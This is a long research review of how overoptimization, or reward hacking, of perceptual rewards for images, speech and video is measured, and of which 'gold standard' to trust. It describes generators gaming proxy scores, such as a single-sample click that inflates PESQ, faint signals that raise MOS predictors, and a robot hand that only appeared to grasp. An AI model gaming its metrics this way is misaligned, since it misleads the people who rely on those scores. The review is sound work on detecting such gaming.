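# What counts as the gold standard when measuring overoptimization of perceptual rewards

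## What has to be measured, and why it needs a gold standard

A perceptual reward is an automatic score that predicts how people will judge an image, a video or a sound, and that serves as a training target. Developers adjust a generator until its outputs score higher, expecting people to like them more. People do at first, but past some point the score often keeps rising while the outputs stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization or, in most papers on image generators, reward hacking. Measuring it requires a second, trusted measure of quality, the gold standard, and pictures and sounds have no obvious one. The problem now affects a large body of work. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) counted more than 200 papers since mid-2025 that apply one family of reinforcement-learning methods to generators of images, video, speech and other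 media.

Automatic scores can give little sign of a failure that is obvious to anyone who looks at the pictures. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the text-to-image generator FLUX.1-dev to raise HPSv2, a score that a neural network computes from a picture and its prompt. The score kept climbing, but at around step 160 the pictures collapsed into severe oversaturation, with colours far stronger than in any natural scene. Three other automatic scores, which the team had kept out of training as independent checks, were all slightly higher for the HPSv2-trained model than for the original: PickScore at 22.62 against 22.42, ImageReward at 1.34 against 1.27, and an aesthetic score at 6.20 against 6.13. A test of how well the pictures followed their prompts fell from 61.3 to 58.8 points, with the largest drop in keeping to the requested style, which hinted at a problem but did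 not point to colour.

### The scores that serve as rewards

Perceptual rewards come in a few kinds.

- Learned preference models for images. People choose between pictures made from the same prompt, and a network learns to predict their choices. PickScore comes from *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), for which users of a web app typed a prompt, saw two pictures and picked one, after which a new picture replaced the loser. HPSv2 comes from *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), whose annotators ranked pictures from several generators. *ImageReward* (2023) drew on 136,892 compared pairs from 8,878 prompts, and its annotators rated each picture for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness before they ranked the set.
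- Aesthetic scores. These predict how attractive a picture is, with no check on whether it shows what the user asked for.
- Signal-quality metrics for video and speech. VMAF, from Netflix, compares a compressed video with the original and predicts how viewers would rate it. PESQ, a telephone-industry standard, does much the same for speech against a clean recording.

The proxy reward of a training run is the score being optimized in that run. PickScore is therefore the proxy when a team trains on it, but not when the team trains on HPSv2.

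These scores often fail to rate a clean picture above a flawed one. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with a visible flaw, such as a duplicated limb or a warped object. Chance would put the clean picture ahead in 50% of pairs. HPSv2 rated it higher in 53%, ImageReward in 68% (with ties counted as half), and the aesthetic score in only 42%. A generator that learns to draw extra limbs therefore loses little reward under some of these scores, and may even gain.

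### How a system gets optimized against a score

In the simplest method, the generator stays unchanged and produces *n* pictures for a prompt. The reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Raising *n* from 4 to 400 increases the optimization and makes the pool more likely to contain a picture that scores well for a bad reason.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. In the most common version in current work on images, the system generates a group of pictures for one prompt (eight in the *Pref-GRPO* experiments) and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the spread of the group's scores. Training makes pictures with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. *Pref-GRPO* traces part of the HPSv2 collapse to the division. When similar pictures have nearly the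 same score, the spread is tiny, and dividing by it makes a meaningless difference in score strongly affect training.

Direct gradient training is possible because the reward is usually a neural network too. The training procedure calculates what small change in each pixel would raise the score, then adjusts the generator's internal settings accordingly. Hong and colleagues report a suspicion from earlier work that this method is especially prone to reward hacking, since the generator learns from the exact slope of the score, including its errors.

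Training runs for hundreds or thousands of steps, and developers save copies of the system, called checkpoints, along the way. They can later use these to measure quality at several stages of the run or to return to an earlier stage. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, tested their models at steps 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 and reported the best of the five. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, built a monitor that checks for early signs of collapse, drops the reward responsible and restarts training from an earlier, stable checkpoint.

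### Two curves, and only one comes for free

Let *t* be the amount of optimization, such as the number of training steps or the *n* of the pick-the-best method. Let *P*(*t*) be the average proxy reward and *Q*(*t*) the true quality of the outputs. In a typical overoptimized run, *P* rises throughout, while *Q* rises at first, flattens, and then falls. The turning point is the value of *t* after which *Q* starts to fall, and a developer would like to stop there.

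Training computes *P* at every step, so recording it takes no extra work. But *P* doesn't show where the turning point lies, because it can rise smoothly in both a healthy run and a ruined one. Finding the turning point requires plotting *Q*, and a researcher must first choose how to measure it. That measure is the study's gold standard. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a study of language models, used a large reward model in place of people because human labels cost too much.

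*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) plots such a pair of curves for images, labelled "proxy score" and "gold score". In one run, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, another text-to-image model, was trained to pass an automatic check of object counts, colours and positions. Over 1,860 steps, the share of passes rose from 0.63 to 0.94. The gold score, an average of three preference models scaled so that the original generator scored 1.00, fell to 0.84. The proxy was a rule-based check rather than a perceptual reward, but the pattern is overoptimization.

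With a different gold standard, the second curve can change direction. Ba and colleagues optimized a generator against CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption, and tracked several other scores. Two of these, ICT and HP, had beforehand predicted 87.6% and 88.5% of human choices correctly. After 400 steps, ICT had risen by 6.2% and HP had fallen by 4.4%. A researcher using HP as the gold standard would report a turning point somewhere after step 100, while one using ICT would find none and might keep training. The scores split because ICT emphasizes the match to the prompt and HP emphasizes what people prefer to look at, but this difference doesn't establish which one should count as quality.

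### Why quality has no answer key

Some properties of a picture have a correct answer that software can check. If the prompt asks for a sign with certain words on it, software can read the sign and count the wrong letters. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of check as a reward, dividing the number of letter edits needed to correct the text by the text's length and subtracting the result from one. No similar check exists for whether a face looks natural or a recording sounds pleasant. Only people can judge those qualities, and their judgments differ.

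How much annotators disagree depends on what they compare. In *Human Preference Score v2*, they agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the older generator GLIDE, but only 65.4% when comparing it with CogView2 and 65.8% with real photographs. Chance would give 50%. The project set "no fixed standard for acceptance" because it considered preference subjective. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators judged the same 400 pairs, and pairwise agreement was 83.8% where both annotators had picked a side. Experts disagree too; for *HPSv3* (2025), a successor to HPSv2, 20 professional artists judged 600 pairs and agreed 80% of the time. The project then trained its score only on pairs where annotator confidence exceeded 95%. This gives clean training data, but neighbouring checkpoints of one run tend to produce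 similar pictures, and similar pictures are the most likely to fall below such a threshold.

The same person can also give different answers on different days. A blemish that is obvious on a large monitor disappears on a phone. A mediocre picture tends to get a better rating among bad pictures than among good ones, because raters spread their ratings across the whole scale whichever pictures they see. A human rating therefore depends on the test conditions as well as the picture, and if a study doesn't account for those conditions, a change in them can be mistaken for a change in quality.

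### Three things that "gold" can mean

Papers call at least three different things the gold standard, or use them as one. None is inherently the gold standard, so a study has to justify its choice by the claim it is meant to support.

The easiest option is to use another model's score. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) did this early for image generators: it checked whether reward functions outside the training objective improved along with the trained one, and called the result a proxy for measuring overoptimization. Such a score can be computed at every checkpoint and is repeatable, but it can be too similar to the reward it is meant to check. When Wang and colleagues trained on PickScore in *GRPO-Guard*, their gold score rose to 1.16 even though the generator was drawing distorted bodies and nearly identical faces. Liu and colleagues had already found the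 same problem in *Flow-GRPO*. Training on PickScore without limiting how far the generator could drift left every quality metric at or above its old level, "likely due to overlap" between PickScore and those metrics, while different random starting points gave almost the same picture. *GRPO-Guard* even uses PickScore in both roles, as the proxy in one run and as the monitor of true quality in others.

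General-purpose AI judges are less closely related to the reward, but they can contradict each other. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on PickScore alone and compared it with the original on 1,000 prompts, where a result within about three points of 50% is close to a tie. The trained model won 46.1% of the comparisons with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge and 51.7% with GPT-5.4, so only the Gemini result showed damage. When they repeated the experiment with their own reward model, the trained model won 50.7% under Gemini and 41.7% under GPT-5.4, so only the GPT-5.4 result showed damage.

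The gold standard can also be the average judgement of a human panel, meaning the people whose judgements a study collects under a stated protocol. Most readers assume this is what "human evaluation" means, and it has more authority than any model's score because the reward was meant to predict people's judgements. But the average depends on who is on the panel. The users of *Pick-a-Pic* judged pictures made from their own prompts, while the annotators of *ImageReward* judged pictures made from other people's. Annotators for *HPSv3* first had to match the artists' verdict on at least 16 of 20 pairs, so their preferences lean towards what artists like. Ban and colleagues put their finished models on Arena, a public site where users vote between two pictures without knowing which system made them, and FLUX.2-dev gained 69 rating points. Their own reward model had learned from about five million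 votes on the same site. The gain does reflect what Arena's voters prefer, but a model that catered to a quirk in their taste would score higher on both the proxy and the gold standard.

The most demanding meaning is the quality that people would endorse after careful inspection, with enough time, at full size, with more than one output in view, and knowing what can go wrong. It differs from a panel's quick average in cases that matter for overoptimization. A rater who compares two portraits cannot notice that the generator now gives everyone the same face, and may well prefer that face. The sameness shows only when many portraits are seen together, such as twenty on a page. Researchers who look through their own samples are trying to apply this standard, but they usually know which pictures come from late in training, and Ba and colleagues call such visual diagnosis "inherently unreliable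 and difficult to quantify". A study can approach careful inspection with trained raters, longer viewing or larger sets of outputs. Each of these also makes the test less like the way ordinary users glance at pictures, and careful raters may still disagree.

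## Using another reward model as the gold standard

A gold reward model is a trained model used instead of people to measure true quality. The method comes from research on text, where Gao and colleagues built a complete experiment around it. Several teams working on image generators have adopted the terms "proxy score" and "gold score", but they run a different experiment, in which a rising gold score is much weaker evidence that quality has risen.

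### The synthetic design

Gao and colleagues studied language models that answer written instructions. Their experiment would have needed very many human labels, because the differences they wanted to measure were small and fitting a curve requires measurements at many points. They therefore treated one reward model's score as the truth and proceeded in four steps.

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) from earlier work on human preferences. Its score became true quality by definition.
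2. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts. In each of 100,000 pairs, the answer with the higher gold score counted as the preferred one, with no randomness.
3. The team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, and kept 10% of the pairs aside for testing.
4. They optimized a language model against each proxy, either by picking the best of *n* answers or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score along the way.

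These reward models learn from comparisons, which determine only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave a model's preferences unchanged. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted each model's scores so that the unoptimized language model averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the probabilities of the tuned system's answers have moved from those of the original. For picking the best of *n* answers it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so going from *n* = 4 to *n* = 400 raises it from about 0.6 to 5.0. The fitted curves use its square root, *d*. With *R* for the gold score, they are:

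- best of *n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α determines the early gain, and β determines how strongly further optimization lowers the gold score. Each curve rises to a single peak and then falls. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, and the team expects it to fail there. They chose the other formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested its predictions by running the experiment up to *n* = 60,000, and the predictions held.

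β shrank smoothly as the proxies grew, so a larger proxy could withstand more optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Penalizing drift from the original model, a common safeguard, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though the team warns that this result may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues also worry that different reward models are substantially correlated, so results from the synthetic setting may not carry over to real ones. They note that labels can differ from what people actually want, because labellers sometimes choose an option that only appears right. For example, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. The synthetic setting cannot reveal a gap between the gold reward model's score and human intent, because that score is defined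 as the truth.

### Later studies of text

Noiseless labels are a simplification, since people make mistakes and change their minds. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested how much this matters. Their theory predicted that the best achievable gold score grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Their gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama, and their proxies were Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons.

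In the noisy version of the experiment, each label was drawn at random. The answer with the higher gold score usually won, but when two scores were close, each answer had a nearly equal chance. As a result, 33.6% of the labels favored the answer with the lower gold score. The predicted formula still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 97% to 99% without noise. With noise, a plain logarithm fitted just as well for the smallest proxy, so the noisy data are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.

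This result is reassuring about random error but tells us little about systematic error. Aouad and colleagues added noise only to the labels used to train the proxies, and they drew each label independently. They kept the gold scores used for evaluation exact. Human raters may share a taste for strong colours or smooth skin, which would bias thousands of labels in the same direction. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

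Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, applied the design to creative writing, which is closer to pictures in that no software can check the answer. They trained a gold model on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. The gold model agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 pairs outside its training data. They then used it to label story pairs for training a set of smaller proxies, and used the proxies to train story-writing models.

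One of their runs clearly shows overoptimization relative to the gold model. Between steps 320 and 460, the writer's rating from its own proxy rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. As in chess, the gap between two ratings implies a probability of winning. These gaps imply that the proxy would prefer the later version's stories about 72% of the time, while the gold model would prefer the earlier version's about 85% of the time.

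The study's main comparison, between proxies that gave only a verdict and proxies that wrote out their reasoning first, is harder to interpret. The reasoning proxies matched the gold model's labels more often on a fixed set of stories, yet writers trained with the verdict-only proxies reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. The gold model was also a verdict-only Qwen3 model, and every proxy and writer came from the Qwen3 family. Training with verdict-only proxies may therefore have produced better stories, or just stories with features that verdict-only Qwen3 models rate highly. Raychev and colleagues raise the second possibility themselves.

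In an audit meant to settle the question, a different judge preferred the verdict-only side's stories in 42 of 80 comparisons (95% interval 42% to 63%), which neither confirms the advantage nor rules it out. The new judge was another verdict-only Qwen3 model, so even a clear win could have been explained by similarity between models of the same family. The stories themselves are more informative. In one of the settings where the verdict-only side had the higher gold rating, 94% of its stories at the peak began with the same line. The gold model compared two stories written for the same prompt, so repetition across prompts did not directly affect its comparisons.

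### What changes when the outputs are pictures

In the synthetic design, the proxy learns from the gold model's labels, so the gold score is the target. Image studies usually use existing reward models for both the proxy and the gold model. Both models have learned from human preferences, but the target is what people think of the images, so the gold score is a second estimate of that target, with its own errors.

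In *GRPO-Guard*, for example, Wang and colleagues calculated a gold score from HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that gives a picture a numerical score. For each model, they divided the trained generator's average score by the original generator's, then averaged the three ratios. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after training on three rewards. GenEval automatically checks object counts, colours and positions, and the text reward measures whether the picture contains the right words. The last column shows the gold score recalculated after adding 1 to every ImageReward value.

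| Training reward | HPSv2 | ImageReward | UnifiedReward | Gold score | Gold score with ImageReward + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.293 | 1.06 | 3.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GenEval | 0.236 | 0.85 | 3.05 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Text accuracy | 0.274 | 0.82 | 3.07 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| PickScore | 0.329 | 1.40 | 3.46 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

After training on GenEval, all three components fell and the pictures got worse. All three rose after training on PickScore, and a reader with only the numbers would conclude that the pictures had improved by 16%. But these are the pictures with distorted bodies and nearly identical faces, which the paper calls impractical for real use. Wang and colleagues had people compare pictures for the GenEval and text runs, but not for the PickScore run, where the gold score rose despite the visible damage.

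The most likely reason for the difference is how closely the reward resembles the gold score. GenEval checks objects with a fixed set of rules and has little in common with a preference model. PickScore was trained on the same kind of human choices as HPSv2 and ImageReward, so an image feature that people quickly approve of can raise all three scores.

The 16% figure also depends on an arbitrary zero. ImageReward's training doesn't fix the zero of its scale, and adding 1 to every score would leave all preferences between pictures unchanged. But it would lower the gold score for the PickScore run from 1.16 to 1.11. Subtracting 1 would raise the gold score to nearly 3, because the original generator's ImageReward score would then be only 0.06 and even a small gain would be large relative to it. In effect, the choice of zero sets the weight of each component in the average. In the table's runs,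 all three components moved in the same direction, so the choice of zero affects only the size of the change in the gold score. When components disagree, it can also determine whether the gold score rises or falls.

The text studies avoid this problem by reporting differences. Gao and colleagues subtract the original model's average, and Aouad and colleagues divide the gain by a fixed standard deviation of the gold scores. An image study could do the same for each component before averaging, so that adding a constant would have no effect.

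### A gold score that includes the proxy

Another approach is to use a second reward model's ratings to adjust the proxy's score, so that poorly rated images score lower. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, trained FLUX.1-dev to draw legible text and found that an existing reinforcement-learning method made the letters so large that they crowded out the rest of the picture. They defined a corrected score, *r*(*û* − 3) + 0.2, where *r* is the text-accuracy reward and *û* is the average of three UnifiedReward ratings, for match to the prompt, coherence and style, each on a scale from 1 to 5. They subtracted 3 because *û* mostly fell between 3 and 4, and added 0.2 to make the charts easier to draw.

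The corrected score eventually declines, while the reward does not. With the existing method, text accuracy rose from 0.58 in the original generator to 0.87 at step 160 and 0.95 at step 400. The corrected score rose from 0.45 to 0.55 and then fell to 0.48, so it peaked somewhere between the original generator and step 400.

That turning point depends on subtracting 3 in the formula. If the formula subtracted 1, the bottom of the rating scale, the corrected score would be about 1.6 for the original generator, 2.3 at step 160 and 2.4 at step 400. The decline would disappear with the same pictures and ratings, as it would for any constant below about 2.2.

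People's votes give some idea of which version is closer to the truth. Wang and colleagues showed 21 people 20 sets of four pictures: one from the original generator, one from their own method, and one from each of the two checkpoints of the existing method. For general quality, people chose the original's picture in 33% of cases and the step-400 picture in 8%. The version with the 3 therefore moves in the right direction between steps 160 and 400, but it puts the badly damaged step-400 model (0.48) above the original (0.45) because its formula lets higher text accuracy compensate for lower quality. The same people mostly rated the trained models as tied on text accuracy, so at least part of the compensation came from gains they could hardly see.

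For training on GenEval, Wang and colleagues dropped the rating for how well a picture matches its prompt, because it rose as the pictures deteriorated. GenEval prompts specify only a few objects and their properties, without detail or setting, so a flat drawing of a red umbrella can match its prompt perfectly. The explanation is sensible, but the existing method's corrected score, which falls from 0.476 to 0.464 late in training, would have stayed at about 0.51 with that rating included. If researchers choose a gold score's components because they fall as pictures visibly deteriorate, the score can illustrate the damage but isn't independent evidence of it. Wang and colleagues say that the score follows the trend of reward hacking but doesn't measure its degree precisely.

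### Held-out models and shared blind spots

Keeping the gold models out of training should help, provided they stay out entirely. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) reported several metrics they called unseen, including an aesthetic score, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv3. But their training method penalizes pictures that rank much higher in their batch under the trained reward than under the aesthetic score and ImageReward. Those two scores therefore influence what the generator learns, even though neither is a direct target.

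The results after training on GenEval are consistent with such an influence. With the new method, the aesthetic score and ImageReward ended slightly above the original generator's level (5.09 against 5.07, and 0.95 against 0.83), while PickScore and HPSv3 ended below it (22.34 against 22.40, and 9.27 against 9.70). This isn't conclusive, because a score for how well the picture matches the caption also rose, and the penalty didn't use that score. For a clean test here, a researcher could use PickScore and HPSv3 and leave out the aesthetic score and ImageReward.

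He and colleagues also used a separate vision model to measure how much the pictures for one prompt differ from each other. After ordinary training on GenEval without a penalty, this measure fell from 21.8 to 15.6. A diversity measure like this would be a useful addition to a gold score like the one in *GRPO-Guard*, which averages scores for individual pictures.

Even a reward model that is never used in training may share the proxy's weaknesses. Hong and colleagues trained an image generator on four rewards or combinations of rewards, and structural flaws such as duplicated limbs and merged objects appeared with all four. Combining a preference model with an object detector helped only partly. In their test on pairs of clean and flawed pictures, UnifiedReward did slightly worse than ImageReward (65% against 68%), so none of the three components of the gold score in *GRPO-Guard* detects such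 flaws reliably. UnifiedReward gave both pictures the same score in 92 of the 202 pairs, so a generator could replace many clean pictures with flawed ones and barely change its UnifiedReward score.

Hong and colleagues then built a detector for such flaws by refining the instructions to a general vision-language model. It scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, and its score did not rise meaningfully during training on the existing rewards. A detector like this is a good additional monitor for a failure that researchers already know about, but it does not protect against failures they have not yet identified.

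### How a shared error distorts the result

Averaging several gold models removes errors that differ between them and leaves the errors they have in common. To see the effect of the remaining error, let *q* be the true quality of a picture. The proxy score is *q* + *p* and the gold score is *q* + *g*, where *p* and *g* are the errors. Suppose *q*, *p* and *g* are normally distributed with mean zero, *q* and *p* each have a variance of 1, and *q* is independent of both errors. The two errors have a covariance of 0.5.

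Now select pictures with a proxy score of 2. The proxy's variance is 1 + 1 = 2, and quality accounts for half of it, so half of the high score is real on average:

expected quality = 2 × 1/2 = 1

The expected gold score depends on everything that the gold score and the proxy have in common, which is the variance of quality plus the covariance of the errors:

expected gold score = 2 × (1 + 0.5)/2 = 1.5

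The pictures are better by 1, but the gold score is 1.5. Selecting for a high proxy score has also selected for a large error *p*, and pictures with a large *p* tend to have a large *g*. In general, the excess is the proxy score times the covariance of the errors, divided by the proxy's variance. It grows with optimization, so the gold score is least reliable late in training, when it is most needed to find a turning point.

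Independent noise in the gold score has no such effect. If the covariance is zero, the expected gold score is 1, the same as the expected quality, however large the variance of *g*. The noise only makes measurements less precise, which can be corrected by scoring more pictures. If its standard deviation is 1, averaging over 400 pictures reduces its contribution to the uncertainty to 0.05. Averaging does not remove the excess of 0.5, however many pictures are scored. A small human panel with unbiased but noisy ratings can therefore be a better gold standard than a model with repeatable scores.

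In this simple model, quality keeps rising, but more slowly than the gold score. Gao and colleagues reason similarly about a proxy with independent noise and point out that such noise alone can never make quality fall. They attribute most of the decline in their experiments to outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data. A shared error can hide a fall in quality. If true quality drops by 0.2 between two checkpoints while the gold model's average error rises by 0.3, the gold score goes up by 0.1. The gold curve turns down only when quality falls faster than this error grows, so a study can place the turning point too late or miss it altogether. The PickScore run in *GRPO-Guard* fits this description, though only human ratings could confirm it. Errors that move in opposite directions make a run look overoptimized when it isn't.

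Researchers can estimate the error that the proxy and gold models share if they have human ratings for some pictures from late in training, in the same units as the two models' scores. They subtract the ratings from each model's scores and check whether the two sets of differences are correlated. Each subtraction needs ratings from a separate group of people, because noise from a single group would enter both sets of differences and look like an error the models share. Mistakes common to both groups will still distort the estimate.

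### When a model is the right choice

The synthetic design still works for its original purpose, which is to study how a proxy fails relative to a known target. The gold score is the target, so it contains no error, and findings about proxy size, the number of comparisons or the effect of a penalty rest on an exact measurement. But the gold score can be wrong as a measure of human approval. A proxy trained on the gold model's labels also learns the gold model's mistakes, so the two necessarily share errors relative to human judgment. In the creative-writing study, the gold model disagreed with 21% of the vote-based labels, and the proxies learned from its verdicts.

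Low cost and dense measurement are also strong reasons to use a model as the gold standard. Aouad and colleagues evaluated each proxy on 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, more than a million in all. Raychev and colleagues rated their writers every ten training steps, usually at 47 points along a run. By contrast, the user study in *GDRO* collected 420 votes per question and covered two checkpoints of the competing method. A dense curve can reveal a sudden collapse that falls between two widely spaced human tests. Another laboratory can also check the published numbers by running the same frozen gold model on the same pictures.

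An image study could have the same advantages if it followed the original design more closely. Researchers would choose one large image reward model as the target, use it to label pairs of pictures, train smaller proxies on those labels, and optimize a generator against each proxy. This would show how the damage from overoptimization depends on the proxy's size or the amount of its training data. The target model would not need to match viewers' preferences, as long as the conclusions were only about proxies and their targets.

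## What listeners and viewers reported when quality metrics were optimized

A gold reward model can share the proxy's errors and therefore miss the damage optimization causes. A more direct test is to optimize a quality metric and ask people to judge the results. Researchers in speech, video and image processing have done this since about 2020, mostly with metrics older than the preference models now used to train image generators. People usually liked the optimized outputs less or noticed no improvement, though viewers in one video study preferred an altered version to the original.

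### Speech trained to maximize PESQ

PESQ predicts the mean opinion score (MOS), the average rating that listeners would give a recording on a scale from 1 to 5. The International Telecommunication Union standardized PESQ in 2001 and later replaced it with POLQA. Researchers who build systems that remove noise from speech still use PESQ as their main benchmark.

In *The PESQetarian*, de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) trained the same noise-removal network in three ways. One version minimized the squared difference between its output and the clean speech. Another, the PESQetarian, maximized only PESQ. The third maximized PESQ plus a reward for distorting the signal, which the team added to expose loopholes in the metric.

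The PESQetarian raised the average PESQ of the test recordings from 1.97 to 3.82, which would have counted as state of the art. The squared-error version reached only 2.78. For each of ten recordings, ten audio experts heard the three networks' outputs, the clean speech and the untreated noisy speech, unlabeled and in random order, and rated each from 0 to 100. They rated the squared-error version best of the three networks and both PESQ-trained versions below the untreated noisy speech. The PESQetarian came last, probably because it added high-pitched artifacts.

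Most other metrics would have shown the damage. POLQA fell from 3.11 for the noisy speech to 1.46 for the PESQetarian's output. But a speech recognizer had almost the same error rate on both (8.3% and 8.5%), so testing intelligibility alone would not have revealed the problem.

### How one altered sample raises PESQ

The network with the added reward for distortion learned to put a very loud click at the start of each recording. The click drowned out everything else, and the team had to cut the first half-second before the experts could judge the speech.

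De Oliveira and colleagues then tested the click alone. They replaced the first sample of each noisy recording, one of the 16,000 numbers that make up each second of audio, with a large constant. This removed no noise, yet the average PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46. That score would have ranked fourth on the task's public leaderboard in June 2024.

The trick works because PESQ matches the loudness of the processed and clean recordings, a step called level alignment, so that a difference in volume doesn't count as damage.

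1. PESQ estimates loudness from the sum of the squared samples, and a single extreme value can dominate this sum. The best constant was typically 666, whose square is 443,556. If ordinary samples lie between −1 and 1, as they usually do in digital audio, the squares of a three-second recording add up to 48,000 at most.
2. The noisy recording therefore appears far too loud, and level alignment turns all of it down, including the noise. PESQ then severely underestimates the noise.
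3. The click itself goes uncounted. The next stage cuts the audio into short windows and fades each one in from zero, which multiplies the very first sample by zero.

The team found this explanation in the code of the slightly modified PESQ they had used for training. They made the metric practically immune to the click by estimating loudness from the 85th percentile of the squared samples, and its scores still correlated at 0.973 with those of the standard PESQ.

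The repair would not have stopped the PESQetarian, which reached its score without a click. A metric can have many loopholes, and designers can repair only those that someone has found. In a further experiment, the team directly adjusted the samples of six noisy recordings to raise PESQ, leaving the beginnings and ends unchanged to rule out the click. PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76, while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73.

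### PESQ as one part of the training target

Few developers train on PESQ alone. They usually add it to a conventional error measure, which should limit the damage. The same group tested this practice in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2026). Their main comparison used three published versions of SB-SGMSE+, a noise-removal system, trained with no, medium or high weight on PESQ.

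Twelve audio experts each listened to 56 pairs of recordings in a soundproof booth and chose the better-sounding recording in each pair. Eight of the pairs were for practice or attention checks. The recordings came from two test sets, one similar to the training data and one with harder, unfamiliar noise. The team converted the choices into Bradley-Terry strengths, which are higher for versions that listeners prefer more often. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the familiar test set and the second is for the harder one. SCOREQ and Distill-MOS are neural networks that predict listeners' ratings without a clean recording to compare against, and COVL is a composite score that includes PESQ.

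| Weight on PESQ | PESQ | POLQA | SCOREQ | Distill-MOS | COVL | Listeners (both sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 / 1.85 | 4.32 / 2.98 | 4.34 / 3.12 | 3.90 / 4.16 | 3.53 / 2.33 | 0.534 |
| Medium | 3.56 / 2.26 | 4.40 / 3.13 | 4.39 / 3.17 | 3.78 / 4.11 | 4.21 / 2.84 | 0.371 |
| High | 3.73 / 2.32 | 4.22 / 2.77 | 4.27 / 2.82 | 3.73 / 3.79 | 4.33 / 2.88 | 0.095 |

The strengths imply that listeners would choose the version without PESQ over the high-weight version about 85% of the time, and over the medium-weight version about 59% of the time. Every metric in the table except PESQ and COVL also ranked the high-weight version last. POLQA and SCOREQ both rated the medium-weight version slightly above the one without PESQ on both test sets, so a researcher using POLQA as the gold standard would have recommended the medium weight. Listeners, however, found the two versions about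 equal on the familiar recordings and preferred the one without PESQ on the harder recordings.

Distill-MOS ranked the three versions in the same order as the listeners did, but it was less successful with a second system, SEMamba. The team compared a version of SEMamba trained with an estimate of PESQ to one trained without it. Listeners preferred the version trained without it (p = 0.03), and their preference was clearer on the harder recordings. On those recordings, Distill-MOS gave a slightly higher score to the version trained with the PESQ estimate (3.82 against 3.77).

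### When several metrics rise together

Papers on noise removal often report PESQ alongside three composite scores: CSIG for the speech itself, CBAK for the background and COVL for overall quality. Each is a weighted sum of simpler measures, including PESQ. The weights alone don't show how much PESQ matters, because the measures have different scales, and a measure that hardly varies between recordings has little influence even with a large weight. De Oliveira and colleagues therefore calculated how much each measure contributes to the variance of each composite score.

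PESQ accounted for 91.1% of the variance in COVL, 69.0% in CBAK and 59.2% in CSIG. These shares would change with other recordings, but they explain why COVL was highest for the version that listeners liked least. If a paper reports gains in PESQ, CSIG and COVL, most of that evidence is PESQ counted three times. Researchers should check for this kind of overlap before treating agreement among metrics as confirmation.

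Metrics computed in different ways can also rise together without any audible improvement. In *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026) took the outputs of seven noise-removal systems and added a faint signal to each recording, designed to raise the average score from four neural predictors: DNSMOS, NISQA, UTMOS and SCOREQ. The predictors differ in architecture and training data, but all four scores rose for every system. For one system, the weaker setting raised NISQA from 3.11 to 4.42 and DNSMOS from 2.96 to 3.45.

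Eleven listeners who work on speech processing then rated ten utterances, hearing all versions of each one side by side. On a scale from 0 to 100, the three sets of altered recordings scored 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2 points below their originals. None of these differences was statistically significant, but such a small test could have missed a real effect. The team therefore also calculated that the data ruled out changes larger than 1.8, 2.2 and 4.3 points in either direction. Any real improvement was therefore small compared with the 8.5-point difference the same listeners heard between two of the original systems.

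This overoptimization is milder than the PESQetarian's, since the recordings did not get noticeably worse. But the altered scores would have moved a baseline system from 13th to 6th place in the challenge the systems were built for, high enough to qualify for its listening test. Distill-MOS scores, which were not used in the optimization, changed by at most 0.03.

### Video that scores higher and looks no better

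The best-known early video examples involve VMAF, Netflix's quality metric for compressed video. In *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues (2019) raised one video's VMAF score from 68 to 74 by changing its contrast, while SSIM, an older measure of similarity to the original, fell only from 0.88 to 0.86. They did not test the result on viewers. Netflix later released VMAF NEG, for "no enhancement gain", a version meant to give no credit for such processing.

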